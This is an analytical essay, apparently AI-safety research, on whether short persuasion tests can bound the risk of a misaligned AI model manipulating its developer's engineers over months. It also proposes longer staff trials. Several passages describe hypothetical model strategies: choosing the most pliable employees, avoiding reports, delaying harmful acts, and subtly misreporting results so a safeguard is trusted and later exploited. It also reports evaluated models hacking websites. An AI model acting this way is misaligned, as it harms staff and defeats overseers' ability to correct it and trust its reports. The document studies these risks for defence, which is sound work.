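A failure rate that looks excellent for a single prison officer could therefore be alarming for an AI company. Approaching many employees would also make the model more likely to be reported. If it approached about 1,000 employees and one in 100 reported the attempt, the company would receive about ten reports. The model might avoid this by approaching only the people who seemed most likely to cooperate, and its ordinary work with everyone would help it choose them.

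An AI company has the advantage of a searchable record of its model's messages, whereas spies meet their handlers in secret and an officer can whisper through a cell door. The Snapchat records helped to convict the young officer but came too late to stop her. An AI company could read its own logs much sooner, but it would have to look for a pattern across many messages, because many of Palmer's favours would have looked harmless one at a time.

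A model also can't share a social life with the engineer. Burkett's officers offer food and drink at every meeting, and aim to become a friend and then perhaps the only person who truly understands the recruit. A model can't go to dinner, which probably weakens both the engineer's liking for it and his sense of owing it something. But social contact is also something other people can notice. Prisoners on Gallant's wing noticed which officer kept returning to the same door, while nobody would notice an engineer lingering with a model, because his job is to spend all day with it.

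The last difference is that the model's aims may be unknown. A prison officer knows that prisoners may want phones, drugs or a way out, and an auditor knows that a client would like the accounts to look good, so both can be suspicious of requests that serve those ends. An engineer doesn't know what aims a misaligned model would have, or whether the one he works with has any. The espionage and prison cases are no help with the second question, because in them somebody was already trying to get something.

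## Can a short test set an upper limit on the risk over months?

To use a short persuasion test in a safety case, a company needs an upper limit that the true risk to its staff over the whole period of use is very unlikely to exceed. The model's success rate in the test is not enough by itself. Dassanayake and colleagues set out conditions under which a test could provide such a limit.

### Three conditions

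They propose that a red team, a group playing the attacker, train a substitute model to manipulate people. The substitute then does realistic work with people who stand in for the staff, and the testers record how often its attacks succeed. This success rate is an upper limit on the risk in real use only if three things are true:

- The stand-ins are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee.
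- The red team's attacks are at least as strong as the real model's would be.
- The company extrapolates cautiously from test to use, for example by leaving a safety margin for risk that accumulates over time.

Dassanayake and colleagues wrote these conditions for tests of a company's safeguards, and also required that the safeguards in the test be no better than the real ones. An inability argument needs the same three conditions because it also concludes from failures in a test that the model would fail in use.

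The length of the test affects all of them. An engineer who reads every request in January may approve them by reflex in June, so the stand-ins have to be as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee is when his guard is lowest. A crowd worker in her first session may not be that easy to manipulate, and Akbulut and colleagues recruited their participants through crowd-working platforms. People who know they are in a study of manipulation also tend to be harder to manipulate, which makes the model look safer than it is.

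Dassanayake and colleagues doubt that researchers could ethically test blackmail, bribery or coercion on people, so another AI system would probably have to stand in for the target. The company would then have to show that this system gives in to blackmail at least as easily as an employee with a career and a family, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that.

A red team can't reproduce a six-month campaign in a ten-minute test. It can make up for some of the missing time by giving the substitute model private information about the target, which a real model might need weeks to learn. But it can't give the target six months' experience of the model doing good work.

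Extrapolation is risky even between tests of similar length. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation vary widely with the scenario and prompt structure, and that models' rankings in one task don't carry over to another. *Levers* gave a more hopeful view of rankings, but it compared different groups of people on the same kind of task. Engineers differ from survey participants both as a group and in the kind of task they do.

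### What artificial experiments can prove

Psychologists have long argued about whether experiments in artificial settings can predict what happens in ordinary life. Douglas Mook defended such experiments in *American Psychologist* in 1983 because many were never meant to do so. They can show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalise, the artificial setting may strengthen their case, because the effect appeared in conditions that should have prevented it.

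If a model can shift a stranger's view of a presidential candidate in six minutes, with no reputation and hardly any knowledge of the stranger, then models can persuade people, and the poor conditions make the result more impressive. This is a good defence of short persuasion tests that find an effect, but it doesn't help those that find none, because the same conditions could explain the model's failure.

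One success is enough to prove that a model can persuade someone, but the claim that it can't persuade employees covers every employee, every tactic and every day of use. Failed attempts in a test, with other people on other days, can make that claim more plausible but can't prove it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, and that current methods can't overcome this limitation.

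That conclusion may be too strong. Engineers often set upper limits on risk by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use. A bridge test, for example, is more convincing if the load is twice the heaviest traffic anyone expects. A persuasion test could likewise favour the model by giving it gullible participants, a file on each of them and no safeguards. If the model still failed to persuade them, that would be much stronger evidence than an ordinary null result. But nobody knows how to simulate the trust and dependence that develop over months, let alone a more extreme version of them.

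Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought Mook might be conceding too much, because an artificial observation can be exactly what you need to test a theory. If a road is wet and you want to know whether it rained or someone washed the road, you could feel the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree beside it. Leaves are nothing like a road, but wet leaves at that height are better evidence of rain than a second wet street, which someone might also have washed.

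On this view, a short experiment could tell us about long relationships if we had a theory of how influence builds up. One theory might be that longer relationships have more influence only because people hear more arguments. If so, twenty conversations in a day should change someone's mind about as much as twenty over a month, and it should make no difference whether the model had done useful work for that person beforehand. Researchers could test both predictions fairly cheaply. A failed prediction would be strong evidence against the theory, while a successful one would only mean that the theory had not yet been refuted. That is normal in science, but a safety case would need a theory that had passed a great many tests, and nobody seems to have one for AI persuasion.

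The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes Greg Mitchell's comparison of laboratory and field results for 217 findings. They mostly agreed, but in 30 cases, or about one in seven, the field result went in the opposite direction. Most of these reversals came from social psychology, which includes much of the research on persuasion. Findings about management and productivity held up best in the field, perhaps because researchers in that area try to recreate the workplace in the laboratory. This is a reason to test models on people doing real technical work.

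Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* also found that large laboratory effects carried over more reliably than medium and small ones. This is a problem for an inability argument, which depends on the laboratory effect being close to zero. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a little chance variation can change the sign of an effect near zero. But a company that finds a tiny effect in a short test still has the kind of result that is least reliable in other settings.

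### From one session to a hundred thousand

Even if the stand-ins were perfect, a company would have far more sessions than any test includes. The numbers in the rest of this section mostly illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

Let p₁ be the chance that a model successfully manipulates an engineer in their first session, and let pₜ be the chance that it does so in session t if it hasn't succeeded before. The risk over T sessions is then

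risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form for the chance that at least one of many queries gets a harmful answer from a model. A short test of newcomers estimates only p₁. The company has to assume the other terms, and the easiest assumption is that they all equal p₁.

Suppose for the moment that they do. Dassanayake and colleagues' example of an acceptable result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If the model never succeeds in the test, this takes about 4,600 sessions, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would have about a 1% chance of getting through that many without a success (0.999^4,600 ≈ 0.01). A test of this size is practical, since *Levers* had more than 70,000 participants.

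Suppose the company has 500 staff who each have 200 sessions a year with the model. That makes 100,000 sessions, in which a success rate of just under 0.1% would produce almost 100 successes. The test can't rule out that many, though there may be none. To show with the same confidence that the company should expect no more than one success a year, the testers would need about 460,000 sessions without a success.

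Stricter targets would require too many sessions to be practical. In the example safety case, the company would tolerate one chance in a million per year that the model copies its own weights out. Supporting that figure with the test alone would take about 460 billion sessions, or more than 50 for every person alive. If the company had other evidence that there is only one chance in 1,000 that the model is misaligned and would try to manipulate anyone, the test would still need about 460 million sessions.

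Engineers ran into this problem with safety-critical software. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* revisits, twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini's argument that every kind of evidence for a system's reliability, from testing to good engineering practice, reaches a limit as the requirement becomes stricter. Combining several kinds raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A safety case about manipulation will probably have to combine kinds of evidence too. A company could also reasonably set a much looser tolerance for the test than for the final disaster.

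The calculations also assume that the model never succeeds during the test. If it succeeds once, the testers need about 6,600 sessions in total to support the same claim. The company would more likely retrain the model to remove the weakness, but it would then have a different model and have to start counting again. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model passes by luck. If a company tested 20 versions in turn, each with a true success rate of exactly 0.1%, there would be an 18% chance that at least one passed this way.

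### Failures that begin after the test

The assumption that every session is as risky as the first may be badly wrong. Suppose a model has no chance of manipulating an engineer in their first 60 sessions together, perhaps because the engineer still checks everything, and one chance in 10,000 in each session after that. A test of first sessions would find nothing even with a million participants. But each of the 500 staff would have 140 risky sessions in the first year, or 70,000 altogether, so the company should expect about seven successful manipulations.

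A longer study could find this kind of failure, but only if it were also large. If 100 people each completed all 200 sessions, 14,000 of those sessions would be risky, and there would still be about a one in four chance that none of the risky sessions produced a success.

Drug regulators face a similar problem with medicines that people take for years. The FDA agreed on a guideline, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), with its European and Japanese counterparts. The regulators noted that most side effects first appear within a few months, but they were concerned that some serious ones might appear only after six months. Under the guideline, a company usually gives the drug to about 1,500 people, follows 300 to 600 of them for six months, and follows at least 100 for a year.

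If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%. Regulators can accept that uncertainty partly because they keep monitoring drugs after approval. At a company with 500 staff, a 3% limit would allow for up to 15 manipulated employees a year.

The comparison gives some support to people who think short tests are informative. If manipulation follows the same pattern as most side effects, a test lasting a few months would reveal most of it, but that is much longer than ten minutes. Regulators also expect larger or longer trials when they have a specific reason to fear late harms, such as results from animal studies or from related drugs. Claude Code users tend to let the agent run without approval as they gain experience, which looks like a similar reason to fear late harms. Unlike a drug, a misaligned model might also delay harmful behavior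 until it has a good opportunity.

### One susceptible person in 500

A test can also miss the danger because nobody in its sample is highly susceptible to manipulation by the model. If one person in 500 is that susceptible, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.998^500 ≈ 0.37). The testers would need about 2,300 people to be 99% sure of including at least one.

Extra sessions with the same participants don't solve this. A company could reach 4,600 sessions by testing 460 people ten times each, but there would be a 40% chance that none of the 460 was susceptible. The test would have as many sessions as one with 4,600 different people, though it would be far weaker evidence about the most susceptible employee.

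Even if such a person takes part, the average effect will barely reflect the change in them. Suppose the model moves one participant in 500 by 80 points and doesn't move anyone else. The average effect is 0.16 points. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of opinions, the margin of error would be nearly four points either way, so the researchers would report finding no effect.

Statistical methods can predict rare failures from smaller samples. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each of a set of questions was to draw harmful information from a model. Even questions the model nearly always refused had a small chance of success. They then fitted a line through the ten riskiest questions and extended it to predict the worst case in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of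 ten of the truth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) split 7,725 questions at random and used 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results.

A similar method could work for persuasion. Researchers could measure how close each participant came to giving in, rather than only whether she did, and use the people who came closest to estimate how the most susceptible person in a larger group would behave. This would make much better use of a short test than averaging the results.

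But these methods work when the test cases and the real ones come from the same source, as a random split guarantees. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for differences between test and use, but not for changes over time. An engineer's 150th session with a model does not come from the same source as crowd workers' first sessions, because both the kind of person and the amount of earlier contact differ. Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times from a fresh start, but they can test a person's first encounter with a model only once.

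Their forecasts of the worst case were also too low about a third of the time. A forecast ten times too low could make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

### How repeated persuasion could add up

In the calculations so far, manipulation either happens in a session or doesn't. But an engineer's opinion can also shift gradually until he grants a request he would once have refused.

A simple model shows how far it might shift. Suppose that an AI persuades someone once a month, that each conversation adds d points to its total effect on her opinion, and that a share r of the total survives until the next conversation. The effect after month n is

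Eₙ = d + r × Eₙ₋₁

and it levels off at

steady effect = d / (1 − r)

If d is 10 points and r is 0.4, which is close to the one-month retention in *Levers*, the effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at 16.7. If r is 0.65, perhaps because frequent contact reminds her of the arguments, the effect levels off at 28.6. Someone who would agree to a request once her opinion had moved by 25 points would agree in the fifth month if r were 0.65, but never if r were 0.4.

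This model is fairly encouraging for short tests. The long-run effect is only 1.7 times the effect of one conversation when r is 0.4, and 2.9 times when r is 0.65. A company could therefore estimate the long-run effect from one conversation and a follow-up survey a month later. If the monthly effect were as weak as the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot suggests, the long-run effect would stay below two points at either value of r.

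The limit holds only if the effect keeps fading at the same rate, and it may not. An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would be practically gone after ten months, but about 15% remained in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. If 15% of each month's effect never fades, and the rest fades quickly enough to leave 40% in total after a month, then adding ten points a month would produce a total of about 30 points after a year. The total would keep rising by 1.5 points a month after that. This is only a possibility, because the ten-month figure is imprecise and comes from a different experiment. But a small lasting remainder could greatly change the total, and a follow-up after one month can't identify it.

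Later attempts at persuasion may instead be weaker than the first. In the short tests, models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the same information is no longer new the second time. The people who are easiest to convince may also change their minds in the first conversation, which leaves the model with those who are harder to convince. A listener who thinks of objections between conversations will also be better prepared when the model tries again.

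If each conversation has half the effect of the one before and r is 0.4, the total is 10 points after the first month, 9 after the second, 6.1 after the third and 3.7 after the fourth. In that case, the short test would have measured the effect at its largest. A first result of 10 points is therefore consistent both with an effect that grows all year and with one that mostly disappears by the fourth month.

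### Why the real risk may be lower than the sums suggest

People who think that short tests overstate the danger can fairly object that these calculations are too pessimistic about the company's risk, because they assume that the model attacks in every session, that each session gives it a new chance to succeed, and that nobody notices the attacks.

A misaligned model would probably attack much less often. If it tried once a year with each of the 500 staff, a success rate of 0.1% would give it a 39% chance of at least one success, whereas 100,000 attempts would make success practically certain. A 39% chance is still far too high, but the difference shows that a company can't calculate its risk from the number of sessions alone.

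The sessions may not be independent chances either. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that everyone gives in about once in 1,000 sessions, or that one person in 1,000 gives in immediately and nobody else ever does. In the second case, further sessions with the other 999 people add no risk, and the chance that anyone at the company gives in is just the chance that it employs a susceptible person, again 39%. A short test of many different people would measure this kind of risk well. So if susceptibility is mostly a fixed trait that shows immediately, the case for short tests is much stronger than the calculation for 100,000 sessions suggests.

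Detection also reduces the risk. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a 1 in 100 chance of being reported, a model that approached staff one after another would, as before, have only about a 9% chance of succeeding before a report ended its campaign. If it instead talked to all 500 of them on the same morning, there would be a 99% chance of at least one report and a 39% chance of at least one success, and the outcome would depend on whether the company reacted before a manipulated employee acted. The reporting rate also needs separate evidence, and a short test can't show whether staff will be as alert after six months as in the first week.

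One manipulated employee may not be enough to cause serious harm. If an action needs approval from two people, and each independently has one chance in 1,000 of being manipulated, the model's chance per attempt falls to one in a million. Over 100,000 attempts, the company should expect 0.1 successes, compared with 100 if only one person's approval were needed. This improvement depends almost entirely on the two people's errors being independent. If the second person is manipulated in half the cases where the first is, perhaps because both read the same summary by the same model, the expected number rises to 50.

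A company can also make later sessions more like the first, so that a short test is better evidence about them. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest having a trusted, weaker AI system remove personal information about employees from the model's memory. This would make it harder for the model to build up a profile of an engineer or remember which approach nearly persuaded him. The researchers expect this to make the model somewhat less useful, since the weaker system would sometimes delete information the model needs for its work, and they don't know how often a company should remove the information. The engineer would still remember the sessions in which the model helped him, so a test on strangers wouldn't account for his trust in the model.

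## What do AI companies test now, and could a longer test be run?

AI companies publish much more about how their models behave in tests than about how the models affect the staff who work with them. Anthropic's assessments are the most detailed and show how close current practice comes to measuring influence on developers.

### A test with a fictional business decision

In 2024 Anthropic ran an experiment that resembles an engineer's situation more than most persuasion tests do. Participants made a business decision for a fictional company, with more documents than they could easily read. A model helped them, and for some participants the researchers had secretly set it up to push for the wrong choice. People with a sabotaging model chose wrongly more often than people with an honest one. A model that pushed hard was no more effective than a subtle one and made people more suspicious.

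Many participants noticed the sabotage, some by checking the model's work. Others accepted the advice without question, so Anthropic thought that apathy or excessive trust might explain the mistakes better than skilful manipulation. That explanation isn't reassuring for a safety case, because months of routine approvals might increase apathy.

The participants did a task with a model's help, as engineers do, instead of listening to it argue. But they had no history with the model and nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic called the experiment small and artificial, and did not take it as evidence that 2024 models posed a catastrophic risk.

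### What the 2025 pilot report covered

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out a broader assessment on Claude Opus 4. They examined nine ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying its weights to an outside server, planting flaws in code or distorting government decisions from within. Winning over the developer's staff is not one of the nine, although it could be a step towards several of them.

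The pilot also excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful acts play a central role. It covers an engineer who approves a dangerous change because he thinks it is routine, but arguably not one who deliberately copies out a model's weights because the model has convinced him that its restrictions are unjust.

Anthropic (2025) did argue against the risk of slow manipulation, but its argument relied on the model's general weakness. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. Such a model would probably fail at a six-month campaign. Anthropic said this evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions, which would include a single well-timed request.

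Three tests supported the claim about hiding. The first gave the model an innocent main task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. When Opus 4 could reason at length, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The second tested whether the model could deliberately do poor research without a monitor noticing, and the third tested whether it could plan around safeguards that applied only some of the time. All three used automated monitors or simulated safeguards, so the results are little evidence of how well the model could hide things from people.

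METR had unusually good access when it reviewed the pilot. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted text and other internal material, received written answers and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk was very low and that low risk on all nine pathways meant low risk overall. It asked, among other things, how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle. An outside reviewer with similar access could also ask how staff respond to the model's requests, and how that changes over time.

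### The risk reports of 2026

Anthropic's newer reports include manipulation in the threat they describe. The February 2026 *Risk Report* defines sabotage to include a model manipulating an organisation's decision-making. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, gives a slow example in which a model misrepresents research results in small ways. The errors compound until the company places unwarranted trust in a safeguard that the model later exploits. This is close to the slow campaign that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, except that the company wrongly trusts the safeguard rather than the model.

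The February reports treat human review as an important protection. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely when models are unreliable at complex work and people are heavily involved in checking it, but highly plausible when models do major technical work with very little oversight. Review by an engineer who approves most requests by reflex falls somewhere between these two cases, and finding out where would require a study of engineers.

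Anthropic also relies on its staff for evidence. It argues that if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, people using them would probably have seen warning signs, and it counts informal observation during ordinary work as a form of monitoring. It uses staff opinion to judge capability too. SmarterX, a marketing site, reports that Anthropic relied ultimately on a survey of 16 employees when it decided that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. If months of working well with a model make staff less likely to notice or report something odd, a lack of warnings is weaker evidence than it seems.

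Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a misaligned model would go unnoticed for many months, because it would expect to see intermediate failures in other models first. This is a reasonable argument about how models develop, but it depends on somebody recognising those failures.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company kept for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The *Risk Report*'s argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The others concern the models' goals, the likely harm and the company's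 ability to limit it. None is about how easily a model could influence staff.

The report depends heavily on monitoring, which can miss problems for a long time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

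Outside review of the August report was also less extensive than in 2025. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a report can test its reasoning but can't add evidence about how staff behave.

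Some of Anthropic's evidence spans weeks. Anthropic says in its assessment of Mythos 5.1 that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This is evidence against a slow campaign, and no short persuasion test could provide it. But monitoring is designed to detect misbehaviour by the model, so it might find nothing if an agent made only plausible requests and staff had stopped checking them. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks, so the 2025 argument from incompetence is now less reassuring.

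Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, provides a good reason to want longer tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST, reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during later internal use, and that a short review was a poor way to test long-running behaviour. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and the final model was much better. Staff work with those earlier versions, so a clean result for the released model doesn't cover everything they were exposed to.

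### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

The framework classes this as misuse, in which a person uses the model on other people. It deals separately with the risk that a model undermines human control on its own initiative. Both parts are relevant to an engineer influenced by his own company's model, but the manipulation threshold was not written for that case. The company's published evidence includes the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which 10,101 members of the public each had one conversation. The definition refers to change "over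 the course of interactions with the model", so it also allows longer tests.

By contrast, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. That would have included engineers, but no engineers took part in the tests. In one test, evaluators graded AI replies to old posts from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and in others one model tried to persuade another.

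In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework to focus on risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

Those measures suit a political campaign aimed at the public, which takes time and can be interrupted by a company. They are less suited to the case of the engineer. If a model persuades him to release its weights, the harm could be severe and nobody could reverse it, so there is a fair case for tracking this narrower risk under OpenAI's own criteria. The revised framework lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a research area, which could include persuading staff, but it does not call for a persuasion test lasting weeks.

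### Four ways to run a longer test

A company could gather some better evidence without teaching a model to manipulate anyone. The designs below mostly measure how people change as they work with a model. They can help show who is susceptible and when, but they can't show how hard a misaligned model would try to manipulate people.

| Design | Length | Relationship | Insider stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
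| Randomised trial among staff | Yes, if start dates are random | Yes | Partly |
| Harmless request late in a collaboration | Yes | Yes | Partly, if staff think the request is real |
| New and long-term users on one review task | Only its after-effects | Partly | Little |
| Study of work logs | Yes | Yes, but mixed with length | Yes |

In a randomised trial, staff would agree to use a model for several months with one of its features assigned at random. Half might have a model that remembers earlier sessions, and half a model that starts afresh each day. Other trials could compare a warm manner with a plain one, or people who keep the same model with people who switch models every fortnight. At the end, everyone would review the same proposals from an agent. Some would contain harmless planted faults, and the researchers would count how many faults each group caught.

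If people whose model remembered them caught fewer faults, the company could easily use that result by limiting memory for staff who approve sensitive changes. But everyone in such a trial works with a model for the same number of months, so the trial would measure the effect of the relationship, not of the length of exposure.

A company could test the effect of longer use when it introduces a new model. Staff often get access in stages, and the company could assign the order at random. If one group began in January and another in June, researchers could compare people who had five months of experience with people who had almost none. Both groups would have used older models before, so the comparison would measure the effect of months with this model rather than months with AI in general.

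The second design places a harmless request during real work. An AI agent might ask an engineer to install a tool the company made for the test, or to give the agent access to a folder of dummy files. Each engineer would get the request in week 1, week 12 or week 24, chosen at random. The scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues did not compare early and late requests in this way.

Agreement alone would be hard to interpret, because a careful person might grant a harmless request. Researchers should also record whether the engineer looked at what the tool did, asked a colleague or checked the company's rules. Another group could receive the same request in a routine company message. If engineers more often granted the request without checking when it came from the agent they worked with than when it came in a company message, and this gap was wider in week 24 than in week 1, the working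 relationship would be the likely cause.

This design comes closer than the others to the action a safety case is about. The engineer is at work, and as far as he knows, the files are real. The design still can't show how he would treat an obviously dangerous request. The researchers would also have to write the requests themselves instead of letting a model invent them.

Researchers could compare new and long-term users in an afternoon by having both groups review the same proposals with the same planted faults. But long-term users chose to stay and have more practice at reviewing, which could also explain a difference between the groups. To help with this, researchers could tell a random half of each group that the proposals came from the model they normally use, and tell the other half that they came from an unfamiliar one. If long-term users caught fewer faults under the familiar name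 than under the unfamiliar one, while new users did equally well under both, the most likely explanation would be trust in the name.

The label involves a small deception, but the test requires no wait because it uses people who have already worked with a model for months. It could also recruit customers who use the same tools and far outnumber staff. These customers would have similar habits to staff, but not the same access.

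Work logs offer the longest and most realistic record. Anthropic already monitors how its staff use Claude Code and checks proposed code changes. The same records could show how long each engineer takes to approve a request, how often they open a change before accepting it, and whether these habits shift over their first year. Nothing would have to be staged, and the engineers' decisions would have real consequences for their work.

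The main weakness of logs is that they don't come from a randomized experiment, so faster approvals could mean carelessness, a better agent or safer work. Researchers can get a useful comparison when a new model arrives. If approvals slow down for a few weeks after each change of model and then speed up again, staff are probably treating the new model as unproven. If approval speed stays the same when the model changes, their trust has probably carried over. Logs also can't show how many harmful requests staff would have approved, since they may not contain any harmful requests.

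### Consent and the Reddit experiment

All but the last of these designs face an old problem in psychology. People can't properly agree to take part in a study unless they know what it is about, but if they know it is about manipulation, they watch for manipulation.

In the r/ChangeMyView experiment, which Gülen described, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in the community between November 2024 and March 2025. Some came from accounts that posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used a model to guess users' age, sex and politics from their earlier posts and tailor its arguments accordingly. They argued that the test would not have been realistic if users had known about it.

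The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and complained publicly in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team dropped its plan to publish. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as fully as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

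A company could not defend a similar experiment on its own employees, because they depend on it for their pay and can't avoid its tools as easily as a Reddit user can leave a forum. A covert test would also damage the trust that makes staff report problems, and the risk reports rely on that reporting as one safeguard.

Psychologists have a compromise called authorised deception. Researchers would tell staff at the start that they might receive a harmless staged request within the next six months, and that the researchers would explain everything afterwards. They would not say what the request would be or when it would come. Many companies already send staff fake phishing emails on much the same terms.

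The warning would probably make staff more careful, so the share who complied would be too low to serve as an upper limit on the risk. It would distort the comparison between week 1 and week 24 less, because both groups would have received it, though some distortion would remain because people may have forgotten it by June. To allow for that, the researchers could repeat the warning to everyone shortly before each possible date.

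Testing could also harm participants in ways that are easy to overlook. An engineer who fails a staged test may feel humiliated or fear for his next promotion. Managers should therefore never see individual results, and an outside group should hold the data. Staff should also be able to refuse to take part without their managers finding out. If a trial gives the model a warm manner, some participants may grow attached to a model that the researchers then take away.

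There is also a security risk, because staff who know that some strange requests are staged might dismiss a real warning sign as part of the study. The safest rule is for everyone to report anything suspicious in the usual way, and for a few people on the security team to know which requests are staged. Those reports would also show how often staff report an attempt.

### What 500 volunteers could show

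Suppose a company recruits 500 staff for a trial and puts 250 in each of two arms. One arm has worked with the model for months and the other has just started. Suppose the company then makes one harmless request of each person, and 5% of the new users grant it without checking it.

Researchers usually want a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

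p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms and n is the number of people in each. The 2.8 combines the two requirements (1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the 80%). With p₁ at 0.05 and n at 250, the equation holds when p₂ is about 0.12. The trial can therefore reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 12%, which means 30 people in one arm against 12 or 13 in the other.

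The trial would usually miss smaller rises. If months of contact raised compliance to 8%, an increase of more than half, the trial would have only about a 28% chance of detecting it. The company would need more than 1,000 people in each arm to detect that rise reliably, and more than 8,000 in each arm to detect a rise to 6%.

A result of no difference would be weak evidence that months of contact have no effect. If exactly 5% complied in both arms, the margin of error would be nearly four percentage points either way, so the true rate among long-term users could still be close to 9%. A company could fairly report that months of contact had not tripled the rate, but it could not rule out a smaller increase.

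Researchers could get more information from the same people by making several requests of each. Ten requests to one person give less information than one request to each of ten people, because someone who grants the first is more likely to grant the others. If that correlation were 0.2, ten requests to each of 250 people would give about as much information as one request to each of 890 people, and the trial could detect a rise to a little over 8%. But an engineer who has had ten odd requests from his agent may guess that he is being tested. The review task avoids this problem, because a reviewer expects to look for faults and can judge dozens of proposals in one sitting.

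Teamwork, by contrast, would make small effects harder to detect. Engineers on the same team share code, habits and gossip, so a company might have to assign whole teams to an arm. With 25 teams of ten in each arm and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the 250 people in an arm would provide only as much information as about 130 independent people. The smallest effect the trial could then detect would be a rise to about 15%.

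Staff are an unusual sample, but that is mostly an advantage here because a company's safety case is about its own staff. Self-selection is a more serious concern. People who feel sure that no model could fool them may be keener to take part than colleagues who have come to depend on one, and the most susceptible person may decline. Work logs would cover both volunteers and people who decline, if the company had a fair way to use them.

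### Finishing before the model is replaced

By the time a six-month study ends, the model it tests may also have been superseded. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, followed by cards for Mythos Preview on 7 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, a joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and a card for Opus 5 on 24 July. A six-month study of Opus 4.6 that began on its release would have produced its first full results in August, when staff had several newer models to choose from.

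Even assessments that don't include a six-month study go out of date quickly. By the time Anthropic finished its pilot report in October 2025, it had released two models that the report did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The August 2026 report covered the situation as of 15 July, nine days before the card for Opus 5 came out.

A company could keep trial participants on the old model, but they would fall behind their colleagues and many would drop out. It would be more practical to let the models change, record which one each person used, and study what lasts through the changes. Whether people read what they approve depends partly on the people and their working practices, so findings about it will probably stay accurate longer than a measurement of how persuasive Opus 4.6 was.

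The pilot report suggests a way to decide how long a result remains usable. Anthropic set out conditions under which its conclusions would extend to a later model, and found that Opus 4.1 met them. A company running a long study of its staff could do the same by stating in advance that the result lapses if a new model is clearly more persuasive in a short test, remembers more about its users, or can do much more without approval. A short test could settle the question of persuasiveness in a few days. The company can check memory and permissions before it gives staff the new model, because both depend on how it sets up its tools.
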